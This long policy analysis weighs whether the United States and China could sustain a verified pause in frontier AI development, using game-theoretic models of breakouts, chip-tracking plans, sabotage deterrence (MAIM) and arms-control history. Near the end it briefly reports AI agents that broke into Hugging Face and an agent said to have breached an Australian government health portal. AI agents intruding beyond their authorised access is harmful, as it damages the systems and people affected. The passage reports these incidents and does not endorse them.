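Nobody has measured the share of the trailing power's progress that comes from diffusion. Gan inferred it from the AI Futures Project's six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time. With the same catch-up time, a four-month lag would imply a share of 94%, and an eight-month lag would imply 58%.

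The leading power could also slow down without stopping. In the model, it keeps its lead if it devotes just under 1% of its chips to capability research, compared with 50% at full speed, because the trailing power's own research is so slow. But the trailing power would end up close behind, leaving almost no time to deal with a surprise. Halving diffusion would lengthen the catch-up time from 12 months to about 15, and cutting the trailing power's own research speed by a quarter would lengthen it to 13.5.

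### Why growing compute shortens the response window

A joint pause can last longer than 12 months because the trailing power isn't catching up during it. Gan's scenario begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field, which takes 18 months at full speed. In this scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 80% if both powers race. It falls to 27% if they first pause for 12 months and continue safety research, to 7% if they pause for 24 months, and to 2.3% if they pause for 36.

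These figures assume that the first power to finish also ends the danger from its rival's AI. If the rival also finishes, even a 24-month pause leaves a 79% risk. The benefit of a long pause therefore depends heavily on what happens after it.

Both powers keep adding chips during the pause. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that research speed rises with its square root, so the amount of research a given AI system can support doubles each year. A trailing power that breaks out after two years starts with four times the research capacity it had on the first day, and the leading power's frontier has not moved. The trailing power would need 8.6 months to catch up if it broke out after one year, and 5.7 months if it broke out after two.

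An inspection system can therefore become too slow even if its detection time stays the same. If inspectors need ten months to discover a breakout, the leading power can still respond to one that begins on the first day of the pause, but by the time they discover one that begins a year later, the trailing power will already have overtaken the leading power.

### What each power will pay to deter a breakout

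Gan gives both powers the same payoffs, with the leading power's listed first in each cell.

| | Trailing power pauses | Trailing power breaks out |
|---|---|---|
| Leading power pauses | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| Leading power breaks out | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

In this model, each power values survival at 1 and control of advanced AI at another 4. They split the 4 equally if they make the same choice. The risk of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Advancing subtracts 0.8 from a power's payoff and pausing subtracts 0.2. A joint pause is worth 90% of 3, minus 0.2, or 2.5 to each power. Advancing while the other pauses is worth 80% of 5, minus 0.8, or 3.2.

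Without monitoring, the pause is a prisoner's dilemma. With monitoring, a power that discovers a breakout in time can restart its own programme, and both then get 1.0. The threat to restart is believable because the power would get only 0.6 if it kept waiting. A power that breaks out therefore gets 3.2 if it isn't caught in time and 1.0 if it is. If the chance of being caught in time is at least 32%, breaking out is on average no better than complying.

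Suppose inspectors would discover a breakout at an average rate of m times a month. Their chance of doing so within a response window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw), which reaches 32% when mw is 0.383. Gan calls this number the breakout temptation. With the initial 12-month window, m must be at least 0.032 to give inspectors a 32% chance. If the window shrinks to six months, m must double.

Monitoring at level m lowers each power's payoff by 27m. A joint pause raises that payoff by 1.5 compared with a race, so a power will accept an m of at most 1.5/27, or 0.056. Monitoring deters a breakout only if the window is at least 0.383/m months. At the highest acceptable m, that is 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window.

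| Month of the pause | Response window in months | Value of pausing, after monitoring costs | Value of racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 1.64 | 1.00 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.30 | 1.00 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.04 | 1.00 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.70 | 1.00 |

The catch-up time falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, inspectors could still deter a breakout, but both powers would rather race than pay for them.

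Even before month 18.9, the agreement offers limited protection. At the minimum level of monitoring, 68% of breakouts would succeed. The most monitoring that the powers would pay for would still miss about half of the breakouts that began on the first day. That protection is enough for a government that cares only about average payoffs, but one that fears for its independence might demand far more. A joint race also remains an equilibrium throughout.

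### What lengthens the pause

How long the pause lasts depends heavily on the cost of monitoring. If it were half as high, the powers would keep cooperating until month 31.8 of a 36-month pause, when too little time would remain for a breakout to succeed before the scheduled restart. If it were twice as high, they would never start cooperating. The agreement also lasts longer when the leading power can respond quickly. If it needed two months to restart its programme after discovering a breakout, the agreement would lapse at month 10.9.

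The two powers can also agree to do equal amounts of safety research and let inspectors check it. Gan estimates that this would cut the risk of catastrophe in a 36-month pause by about a third. In the game, this lowers the risk from 10% to 6.8% and raises the value of a joint pause from 2.5 to 2.6. A breakout is worth no more than before, because the research commitment ends when one side breaks the deal. The critical window shrinks to 5.44 months and cooperation lasts until month 25.5. This gain disappears if checking the safety research raises the cost of monitoring by more than 27%.

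#### When the trailing power expects less than half

A leading power with a head start would probably win more than half of the contested races. Gan calculates the effect of giving it 60% of control and the trailing power 40%. For the trailing power, a joint pause is then worth 2.14, a race 0.76, and a successful breakout still 3.2. Its breakout temptation rises from 0.38 to 0.57, the critical window lengthens to 11.15 months, and cooperation lapses after 2.9 months.

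The calculation assumes that the trailing power's share is 40% both under the agreement and in a race. Suppose the agreement instead promised it 50%, while a race would still give it 40%. Gan doesn't consider this case, but by the paper's formulas, the critical window would be about 7.2 months and cooperation would last until about month 17. The leading power would still gain from the deal, so an equal split is within the bargaining range. Better terms for the trailing power can make a pause last longer, provided it believes the promise.

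#### When the powers are close to equal

Giving the trailing power equal technology would shorten a pause. If it were six months behind but had as many chips as its rival, it would catch up in 4.4 months. At the baseline cost of monitoring, an agreement could not begin. At half that cost it could, but by the same formulas it would last only about five months.

If the powers are level, a breakout immediately puts one of them ahead. The response window then depends on how large a lead must be to be decisive. If a decisive lead is 12 months of full-speed progress, an agreement between equals can last until month 12.4. If it is six months, no agreement is possible at the baseline cost. Parity would answer the trailing power's objection to a freeze, but it would also remove the warning time that the gap provides.

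### How far to trust the dates

Gan says there is no evidence to guide the choice of values for survival and control. The assumed cost of monitoring also looks high. On the first day, each power spends 0.86 on monitoring, more than the 0.8 it would spend on development in a race. If monitoring actually cost only a small fraction of what development does, a pause could last much longer.

Gan also assumes that the response window for a breakout by the leading power stays at 12 months, although the leading power's chips multiply too. If the window shrinks as those chips multiply, cooperation ends at month 12.4, provided that 12 months of full-speed progress would be decisive. If the leading power would instead have to complete all 18 months of development, cooperation still ends at month 18.9, even with the shrinking window.

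Whether a temporary lead is worth having also matters. Suppose the trailing power breaks out on the first day and the leading power doesn't notice for 36 months. The trailing power overtakes it, but then has nobody to copy, and its own research runs at 13% of the leading power's pace. The leading power restarts on schedule and still finishes first, in month 39.6. The breakout is therefore a threat only if the trailing power can use its temporary lead, perhaps to attack or coerce its rival.

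If all that matters is who finishes first, the trailing power would have more to fear from a secret programme by the leader than the leader would from one by the trailing power. This reverses the usual American worry about Chinese cheating. Under the same assumption, Gan's formulas suggest that the two sides could deter a breakout until about month 23.

The danger of a race also affects how long cooperation can last. The game assumes a 40% risk of catastrophe in a race, half the 80% in Gan's own scenario. At 80%, a leading power that discovered a breakout would rather keep waiting than join the race. Its threat to race becomes believable only after six months of safety research, and cooperation is then possible only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. At 28%, the threat is believable from the start, but a pause offers so little benefit that cooperation lapses almost at once. In Fudenberg and Koh's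 model, by contrast, high danger encourages restraint because a cheater would risk its own future.

The explanation for why the window shrinks is more convincing than any of the dates. As long as the number of chips a government could use for a breakout keeps growing, the same gap protects its rival less each month.

### Plan A's five-year pause

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, presents Plan A, under which the United States and China would pause from 2035 to 2040, as "a recommendation, not a prediction." Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a blogger who helped write the plan, explains how the two governments would prevent cheating. They would require chip factories to supply only licensed customers, and would send auditors to check. They would also trace existing chips through sales records and move nearly all of them to data centres that both sides can inspect.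 The planners expect the governments to find 98.5% of existing chips.

A 60-month pause appears at first to fail Gan's test by a wide margin. Extending the test's equations beyond 36 months, with the other values unchanged, shows that halving the cost of monitoring would sustain cooperation only until about month 37. Monitoring would have to cost about a sixth of the baseline for the powers to cooperate until the restart was so close that a breakout would be pointless.

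In Gan's model, however, a cheating trailing power secretly runs its whole programme, while under Plan A it would have only the chips that inspectors missed. If those were 1.5% of its stock, and inspectors tracked every new chip, its own research would run at about 12% of its normal speed. The same equations then give a catch-up time of about 33 months, which would not shrink because the hidden stock would not grow. Even with 10% of its chips hidden, the trailing power would need about two years to catch up.

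These estimates are rough, and Gan's treatment of diffusion may make them too short, since a project with few chips might be unable to use everything it copied. Astral Codex Ten reports that the planners expect a hidden project to need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, which is harder than matching frontier AI whose development is paused.

Tracking chips does less to prevent an open breakout, in which a government expels the auditors and takes over its own data centres. Its rival would know immediately. But if each side's chip stock doubled every six months, after five years it would be about a thousand times as large as when the pause began. A trailing power that used all its chips near the end of those five years could catch up in less than two months.

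*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes two ways to reduce what a government would gain by leaving a pause. Each power could hold a switch that disabled its rival's newer chips, or each could build its new data centres in countries where its rival could destroy them without starting a world war. The United States might build in Mongolia, for example, and China in Canada. Either measure would remove much of the gain from leaving, but each government would have to trust its rival to use the switch or attack the data centres only after a real breach.

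#### Whether to limit chips or ideas

Plan A slows the discovery of better algorithms and lets the number of chips grow. A contributor to the forum discussion *Additional research for Plan A* explains that algorithms, unlike chips, spread to secret projects. The plan therefore helps against secret projects but leaves more chips for an open breakout.

In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one commenter prefers to restrict the chip supply and let algorithms improve, and thinks this might gain 15 to 30 years. The potential for an open breakout would then grow more slowly, but better algorithms would let a secret project do more with the chips it had. Another commenter fears that researchers will eventually find an algorithm efficient enough to produce superintelligence on modest hardware, which would make counting chips much less useful.

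The pause's planners do not want it to last indefinitely. Arms agreements can break down, and Astral Codex Ten gives the example of New START, the treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, which Russia suspended in 2023 and which expired in 2026. A longer pause also gives a secret project more time and lets ordinary hardware match the computing power of today's giant data centres.

The plan also assumes that the leading power will accept parity. Both countries would raise the permitted level of capability together, and everyone in the world could use the resulting AI. The planners think China would agree partly because it is losing and would gain from an enforced tie. The United States agrees because the scenario gives it unusual foresight. Without that foresight, someone would still have to persuade Washington to give up its lead.

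### When inspection endangers the inspected state

Gan counts the money spent on monitoring but not the security risk of what inspectors might learn. Coe and Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019) that this risk is the main obstacle to arms control. Inspection has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying but not so much that its rival could exploit the information in a war or an arms race, and for some weapons no level of inspection does both.

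In their model, one state can arm and the other can monitor it. If monitoring revealed only whether the first state was arming, the two could always find a deal, however tempting it was to cheat, because the first state could allow more inspection until its rival was likely enough to detect any cheating. But if inspection also exposes weaknesses, the inspecting state may gain more by attacking or arming than by keeping the deal. Because it cannot commit to not using what it learns, the first state refuses inspection.

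In Gan's example, the risk that monitoring exposes secrets could prevent an agreement. At the start of the pause, cooperation is possible only if monitoring costs less than 47 per unit, and the baseline cost is 27. If a government treated the risk to its secrets as equivalent to three quarters of that cost, the total would be 47.25, just over the limit. A leak would do further damage if it helped the trailing power copy the leading power's methods, because faster diffusion would shorten the response window.

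Iraq in the 1990s shows how the problem can lead to war. The government had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The office responsible for hiding the programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had infiltrated inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as evidence that he still had weapons. Coe and Vaynman draw partly on captured recordings of Iraqi officials discussing the danger that inspections posed to the regime.

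Between the world wars, states limited battleships without inspections, because spies and reporters could see a battleship under construction. Limits on aircraft would have required access to factories that could switch from civilian to military production. Britain resisted such access, partly because inspectors would have discovered how low its stocks of war material were. In the Cold War, the ability to count missile silos by satellite made SALT I possible after similar talks had failed in 1964.

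Better inspection methods can also solve the problem. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections to check limits on intermediate-range missiles, then realised it could not accept them itself. The Soviet Union refused them too. For the 1987 treaty, American negotiators found a way to monitor a missile factory with a sensor that showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of the permitted ones.

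Coe and Vaynman's evidence is strongest where it shows what officials feared, and weaker on the Soviet side, where fewer internal records are available. AI combines features of their easy and hard cases. A large data centre is as hard to hide as a battleship, but the work inside it can change as easily as production at an aircraft factory. The data centre may also hold the model weights and research methods that a rival most wants to steal.

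### What AI inspectors could check

Inspectors would have to confirm that declared data centres did only what the agreement allowed, and that neither power was hiding others. Satellite images, electricity use and sales records can help them find data centres, but checking what the chips are doing requires new technology.

Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* lists three claims that verification technology might prove. A data centre could show that it was only running models, not training them, that the model it ran had passed agreed tests, or that a training run used an agreed program and dataset. Amodo has an interest in this work succeeding, but its list shows how narrow the questions put to a data centre could be.

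To check the first claim, an inspector could keep a sealed copy of the approved model and rerun a random sample of its recorded requests on a trusted computer. If the new answers matched the recorded ones, that would be evidence that the chips had done the declared work. A strict limit on the data entering and leaving the site would make a large training run harder to hide. The trusted computer could report only whether the answers matched, much as the missile sensor reported only whether a missile was banned, so inspectors would learn little about the model or its uses.

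The financial cost may also be low. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the first equipment would cost less than $10 billion, and monitoring would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre. If those estimates are right, monitoring would be much cheaper than in Gan's example, where it costs more than the entire development programme. However, nobody has shown how often the equipment would catch cheaters.

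In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that both governments would still have to trust the original chip declarations, the monitoring hardware and the people who interpret its results. He adds that the planners themselves say work on physical inspection and large-scale monitoring has not started or is not on track. This is a serious problem for a deal in 2029. Astral Codex Ten reports that the technology could be ready in one to two years, but that estimate assumes someone does the work of building it.

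The Institute for Progress (IFP) recommends that the US government and industry develop prototypes together, set up hardware for testing them and build a fully verifiable data centre. These are proposals for basic development, so governments do not yet have a finished system to install.

An outright ban might be easier to check than a limit that rises over time. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026) would prohibit dangerous research as well as limit computing power. Scher and colleagues think their methods would be technically sufficient today but could become less effective as AI improves. In the 2025 version of their proposal, they accept that verification could leak sensitive information and that the United States would give up its technological lead. They consider the danger of a race worse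 than these drawbacks, but a leading power afraid of subordination might disagree.

If a crisis forced the two governments to act soon, they would have to rely on existing tools, which *The scramble getting in position to pace the frontier* lists as spies, satellites, inspectors and export data. These can find large buildings and trace shipments of chips, but they reveal much less about what a data centre is computing. A hurried agreement would therefore probably have to start with limits on chips and data centres, as the naval powers started with battleships. It would have to postpone limits on research until inspectors had a safe way to check them.

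## Sabotage and preventive attack

A state that cannot get acceptable terms, or does not trust its rival to keep them, might try to stop the rival's project by force. A preventive attack aims to weaken a rival before it becomes too strong to resist. The trailing power can be tempted to attack before the leader's advantage becomes decisive, and the leading power before its rival catches up. Promises of future restraint do little to remove this temptation because of the commitment problem.

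### When attacking seems better than waiting

Let p be the probability that the rival will gain a decisive advantage if nobody stops it, and L the loss this would cause. Let q be the chance that an attack would prevent it, and K the cost of attacking, including any retaliation. Waiting costs pL on average. Attacking costs K plus (1 − q)pL, because the attack may fail. A state does better to attack if

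pL > K/q

In words, the expected loss from waiting has to be larger than the cost of attacking divided by its chance of success.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state counts subordination as a loss of 100. It sees a 40% chance that its rival will gain a decisive advantage, and a 50% chance that an attack would prevent this. It should attack if it expects to lose less than 20 by doing so. If the rival is moving its project to better-protected sites, and an attack's chance of success will soon fall to 20%, that threshold will fall to 8. A state that expects to lose 15 by attacking would have to attack now or not at all, even if another year would give it much better evidence of what its rival is doing.

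The same inequality applies to both powers, but the leading power has more alternatives. It can speed up its own AI development or tighten export controls, while a trailing power that cannot catch up may see attack as its only way to protect itself. Karl Mueller, writing on deterrence in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, gives reasons why China might still not attack. It might expect to copy American advances and put them to better use, so an attack would destroy something it wanted. It might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company.

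Fear that a rival will lose control of its AI can strengthen the case for attacking it. Evidence that the rival is developing AI carefully might reduce that fear, but a promise to treat the losers well would not.

Leaders act on their own estimates of all four numbers, and those estimates may be badly wrong. A government that believes AI will overcome nuclear deterrence could attack even if Fearon is right that it will not. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, examines which conditions make such an attack more likely. According to the newsletter Import AI, their findings create a dilemma for anyone advising governments, because leaders who believe in powerful AI are more likely to attack. Telling a government how much is at stake could make it more careful or more aggressive.

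### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang argued that states could turn this temptation into a source of stability, which they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). If one state bids for sole control of superintelligence, its rivals will disable the project by covert sabotage or, if that fails, by open force. The rivals have reason to act whether they expect the state to control its AI or lose control of it, since either could threaten their survival. A state that foresees this has little to gain from the bid, so it holds back.

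The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which either superpower could destroy the other even after being attacked. MAIM, however, relies on striking first rather than on retaliation. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. They use the difference to answer Peter Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, one of several critiques of MAIM. Wildeford and his colleague Oscar Delaney had objected that retaliation would be less reliable than in a nuclear standoff and that victims might not know who had attacked them. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat of sabotage can deter a project without retaliation, and even if nobody can identify the saboteur.

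MAIM's proponents do not expect it to last as long as nuclear deterrence has. They hope it will hold off superintelligence for some years, until states can build a more stable system based on verification.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) sets out what the threat of attack would require. States need clear red lines that would provoke an attack if crossed, a way to see when a rival crosses one, and the ability and will to carry out the threat. Security at the main AI projects has to be strong enough to keep out terrorists and criminals, but weak enough that rival governments can watch the work and interfere with it. That weakness would be awkward for the United States, where Amodei and others want stronger protection against model theft.

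### Seeing the rival's progress

*Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) models how the risk of preventive war depends on what rivals can see. In the model, a state can make a military investment that would cause a large and rapid shift in power. If its rival is certain to see the investment, there is no war, because the state does not make an investment that would provoke a preventive war (Monteiro, *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?*). If the investment might go undetected, the state may hope to finish before its rival can respond. The rival knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence.

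A simplified example shows how this can lead to attacks on states that have not armed. Suppose a rival would lose 100 if a state's secret weapons programme succeeded, and would lose 20 by attacking, which always stops the programme. The rival would have no reason to attack if the state never armed, but the state would have reason to arm if the rival never attacked, so in equilibrium both choose unpredictably. The rival is indifferent between attacking and waiting when it sees a 20% chance that the programme exists, because it then expects to lose 20 either way. Four in five of its attacks would hit a state with no programme.

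If attacks worked only half the time, the rival would need to see a 40% chance before attacking, and three in five attacks would be mistaken. When attacks are more effective, a larger share of the victims can therefore be innocent. Debs and Monteiro reach a similar result and apply their argument to the Iraq War.

Rivals can see only part of an AI project, since large data centres are harder to hide than new methods. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that watching a rival's progress is harder than the MAIM proposal acknowledges. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr recalls being one of a group of RAND researchers who predicted that the two sides would watch each other with an intensity "verging on paranoia". The researchers feared a balance in which a misreading could start a war.

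Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence, and that states would be tempted to attack with or without MAIM. They argue that the threat of sabotage gives both sides a reason to accept inspections, which would make misreadings less likely. They are right that secrecy would be dangerous anyway, but an announced threat also gives the leading project a stronger reason to hide, and the inspections they hope for do not exist yet.

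It is also easier to detect an AI project than to judge what it will lead to. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, expects China to follow American development closely and to have months or years to notice rapid automation of research, but he adds that influential people in China seem more doubtful than Americans that today's kind of language model will lead to superintelligence. Beijing might therefore have accurate reports and still realise too late what they meant.

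### Where the line lies

Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing the line at fully autonomous AI research, in which a large fleet of AI systems designs its successors without human help, as distinct from research in which AI assists people. David Abecassis, another critic, objects that such a process could produce superintelligence in days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the process would take months to years according to most projections, and that states could use the same monitoring to enforce an earlier limit if necessary.

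A state could also approach the line gradually. Delaney describes how the United States might add computing power and enlarge its training runs in small steps, none of which would give China an obvious moment to intervene. AI already helps build its successors, and no single event marks the shift from helping to full autonomy.

Hendrycks and Khoja think that a vague red line can still deter. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying exactly how destructive, and no rival has taken down the power grid. The reasoning is sound for a state that takes the threat seriously. If each further step in development is worth 1 to the leading power and an attack would mean a loss of 20, it should stop once the next step carries more than a 5% risk of attack, even if it doesn't know where the line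 is.

This works only if the leading power estimates the risk correctly. If it puts the risk of attack at 2% when its rival has already decided to attack, it will take the step. A blackout is also sudden, and both sides would recognise it at once, while a growing share of automated research is easy to dispute. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that both powers must believe that pressing ahead carries a substantial risk of sabotage or military escalation. Hendrycks and Khoja expect continued talks to bring beliefs closer. If talks fail, they say, early and limited sabotage would itself show that a state had crossed a line, though this means the first clear warning would be an attack.

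### How long the damage would last

The RAND critics also doubt that sabotage would be a harsh enough punishment to deter a state. A state loses its project whether it stops voluntarily or its rivals destroy it. If the two outcomes are about equally bad, the state may as well continue and hope to succeed.

Deterrence then becomes demanding. If, for example, superintelligence is worth 100 to a state and the attempt costs 10, the attempt is worthwhile whenever the state has more than a 10% chance of escaping sabotage. To deter it, rivals would need at least a 90% chance of stopping it. If the attempt cost 40 because the state had to protect everything it built, a 60% chance would be enough. Hendrycks and Khoja rely partly on this added cost. They argue that MAIM is useful even against a determined state, because protection would divert resources from research and insisting on it would reveal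 the state's intentions.

Analysts disagree about whether anyone could stop a large AI programme. Mazarr says that, without using nuclear weapons, neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory. Hendrycks and Khoja stress that frontier projects depend on a few huge data centres and fragile supply chains, which would take much time and effort to protect. Both claims may be true, since a state could delay a rival's leading projects without destroying the rival's AI industry. The rival would still have its researchers and their knowledge, and would probably rebuild with better protection.

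A delay could still matter a great deal when the gap is short, because the trailing power could use it to close most of that gap. The leading power would then have good reason to suspect that its rival was using safety as an excuse to overtake it. Delaney expects that an attacker would provoke American escalation if it kept racing, and thinks that a China worried enough to attack would probably accept limits on its own development too. The threat to attack is more believable, and less provocative, if it comes with an offer to accept such limits.

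### Keeping an attack limited

An attack strong enough to stop a rival's AI project may start a war, and a milder one may not stop it. Mueller thinks nuclear weapons discourage large attacks on either country's AI industry. He also thinks attacks below some threshold would be very unlikely to bring a nuclear response, but nobody knows exactly where that threshold is. Small covert attacks are hardest to deter, because the attacker may hope to escape blame, but they also tend to do less damage.

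Threatening to sabotage the attacker's AI in return may do little to deter an attack. Mueller and two RAND colleagues note that a state losing the race might willingly give up its own weaker programme to destroy a stronger one. The leading power would then have to threaten something worse, which makes escalation more likely if the threat fails.

The risk of war can easily outweigh the benefit of an attack. In the example where an attack is worthwhile only if the attacker's expected loss is below 20, suppose that loss is 15 without a wider war. A 10% chance of a war twice as bad as subordination would raise it to 35, so the state should wait. If both governments reason this way, fear of war makes them less likely to attack each other's AI projects, but it also makes their threats of sabotage less believable.

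Hendrycks and Khoja recommend agreeing on a series of steps in advance, so that a state could raise the pressure gradually and its rival could back down at any point. They also reject RAND's description of the threat as "unilateral and coercive", arguing that sabotage is self-defence against a rival's aggressive bid for dominance. A government under attack is unlikely to agree. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that deterrence is likely to be temporary because hardware and algorithms will keep improving. It could eventually end in escalation, they argue, if the two states go on threatening each other, but it would give researchers and governments more time to prepare.

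Delaney tries to quantify the whole argument. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If China does expect this, he gives a 60% chance that it will delay American development by at least six months, and if it does, a 60% chance that Washington will back down rather than risk a world war. The chance of all three is about 25%. These estimates are one researcher's judgements, and raising or lowering each by ten percentage points changes the result to 39% or 15%.

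Delaney's calculation covers only China. Like Hendrycks and Khoja, he thinks Russia might have more reason to attack because it has little hope of competing in AI. A bargain between Washington and Beijing would not remove the danger of a Russian attack.

### The Chinese bomb, 1963–64

In the early 1960s, the United States considered a preventive attack on China, then a much weaker rival. President John F. Kennedy and his advisers discussed bombing China's nuclear facilities or using covert paramilitary forces against them, and raised the possibility with Taiwanese officials, according to the National Security Archive (2001). In 1963, Kennedy had his national security adviser and a close family member ask the Soviet ambassador whether the Soviet Union would ignore such an attack, according to the history magazine Origins.

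Historians disagree about how seriously Kennedy considered a preventive attack on China's nuclear program. Burr and Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, think he wanted to explore joint action with the Soviet Union, by force if necessary. Lawrence Freedman thinks he had no particular plan and was not pressing for a strike.

A State Department study of October 1963 weakened the case for attacking. According to the National Security Archive, it accepted that a bomb would help China deter attacks on its own territory. But it found that the bomb need not restrict American responses to aggression elsewhere in Asia, and that even intercontinental missiles would not remove the basic inequality between the two countries. It concluded that "present policies require no change", and Secretary of State Dean Rusk received it favourably, according to The Diplomat's *How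 a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017).

In September 1964, President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers decided that they would rather let China test a nuclear bomb than attack without provocation. They left open the option of striking China's nuclear facilities if the two countries were already fighting for another reason. China tested its first bomb on 16 October. The United States had put great effort into watching the programme, but as late as August its intelligence agencies thought the test would probably come after the end of the year.

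This case is hard to reconcile with the view that shifts in power naturally lead to preventive attack. The United States was far stronger than China and could expect it to get the bomb soon, yet did not attack. The study suggests that American officials could tolerate a Chinese bomb because they expected to keep most of their advantage. If China was certain to succeed without an attack, and an attack had a 50% chance of preventing this, a loss of 20 from a Chinese bomb would justify an attack only if the attack itself caused a loss below 10. If the loss from the bomb were 100, an attack that caused a loss of up to 50 would be justified.

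A state that expected its rival to gain a decisive advantage from superintelligence could not reason this way. The argument is therefore more reassuring about a leading power whose rival is catching up gradually than about a trailing power that thinks it is running out of time. The advisers' exception for a war already under way may also apply to AI. Delaney thinks attacks on American AI infrastructure would seem less outlandish if fighting had begun over Taiwan. In March 2026, during its conflict with the United States, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain.

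### Making an attack less tempting

Mazarr proposes a strategy without threats to attack AI projects. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's programmes, while each improved its intelligence gathering, kept up in AI and made its infrastructure harder to disable. He argues that the Cold War stayed peaceful because each side could survive a first strike and retaliate, whereas MAIM would make first strikes part of the system. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) similarly recommends resilience over trying to win or restrict the race.

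Mazarr is confident because he thinks superintelligence will emerge in many small steps, at different times in different fields. If so, no single advance would make a rival helpless, and neither power would reach a moment when it had to act or submit. This fits Powell's finding that slow shifts in power are easier to bargain over than sudden ones. If automated research instead caused a sudden leap, better defences might not save the power that fell behind.

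Protecting data centres makes an attack less likely to succeed, which should make attacking less tempting once the protection is in place. During construction, however, the rival can see its chance of a successful attack shrinking. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a secretive and heavily protected race would cause panic. Hiding and scattering chips would also make them harder for inspectors to count if the two powers later agreed to a pause.

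Some measures avoid most of these problems. Mueller recommends better ways to identify who carried out an attack, which would make covert sabotage riskier without threatening anyone else's AI. He also advises a leading power not to exaggerate the military potential of AGI when its rival already feels insecure. He concedes that this advice might have little effect even if Washington followed it, because AI companies have strong incentives to make large claims to attract investment.

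## What Washington and Beijing believe and have agreed

The argument that the race is unstable depends on both governments seeing AI as a matter of survival, because they fear subordination, loss of control or both. Speeches are weak evidence of either fear, because a politician can talk about survival to win money for an industry, or about safety to look responsible abroad. What a government spends to stay ahead, or gives up to make AI safer, is better evidence.

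### What Washington fears

President Trump talks about AI as a contest with one winner. In November he told reporters that the United States was first, China was second and nobody else was close. "But whoever wins SI wins," he added (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). SI stands for "super intelligence", the term his administration now uses for AI in general. The White House titled its July 2025 AI plan "Winning the Race".

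Other officials agree with him. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, who handles much of the relationship with China, told CNBC on 20 November that the United States "must stay ahead". Bessent also said that developers should answer for what they create, but he put staying ahead of China first. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, said in September that a moratorium would make the country lose its edge over China and that AI companies could regulate themselves, according to Sputnik's *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026). Johnson was responding to a debate that Amodei had started, in which Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had sided with Amodei.

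These officials clearly want to win, but it is less clear that they think losing would end American independence. Trump told Fox News that he could accept "reasonable" regulation, but not if it destroyed trillions of dollars of value, which is a commercial objection. In December Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's top policy official, said Washington wanted "strategic stability" with China and a favourable balance of power in the Indo-Pacific, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). He seems to expect the rivalry to continue for a long time, rather than end when somebody builds superintelligence.

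American chip policy is mixed evidence too. A government that thought a Chinese lead would be fatal would be unlikely to let Nvidia sell China the H200, which is still the company's best chip Chinese companies can buy under licence. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened its rules, including those for foreign data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. But it did so during a scandal over allegations of Chinese spying at Nvidia, which Beijing calls groundless, so domestic politics may explain the change as well as fear does.

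There is less evidence that Washington fears losing control of AI. Two days before Xi Jinping's talks at the White House in September, Trump told the United Nations that the United States would reject any global mechanism to control AI. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) reports that on the day of the talks he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that the Justice Department was its guardrail. VOA reports that in November he called AI "almost completely good" but said it had some bad elements that people had to watch.

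Bessent describes the danger mostly as one of hostile users. He told CNBC that AI attacks come from Chinese models and that the best defence is for American laboratories to stay at the frontier, which turns a safety problem into a reason to race. His account leaves out the agents running on OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face, and the OpenAI agent that Australia says breached a government health portal.

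Some American politicians want to stop advanced AI development. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the House, called in November for Congress to pause it and ban superintelligence. The administration takes a much weaker position. It is concerned enough about accidents to want a way to discuss them with Beijing, but it does not think they justify slowing American companies down.

### What Beijing fears

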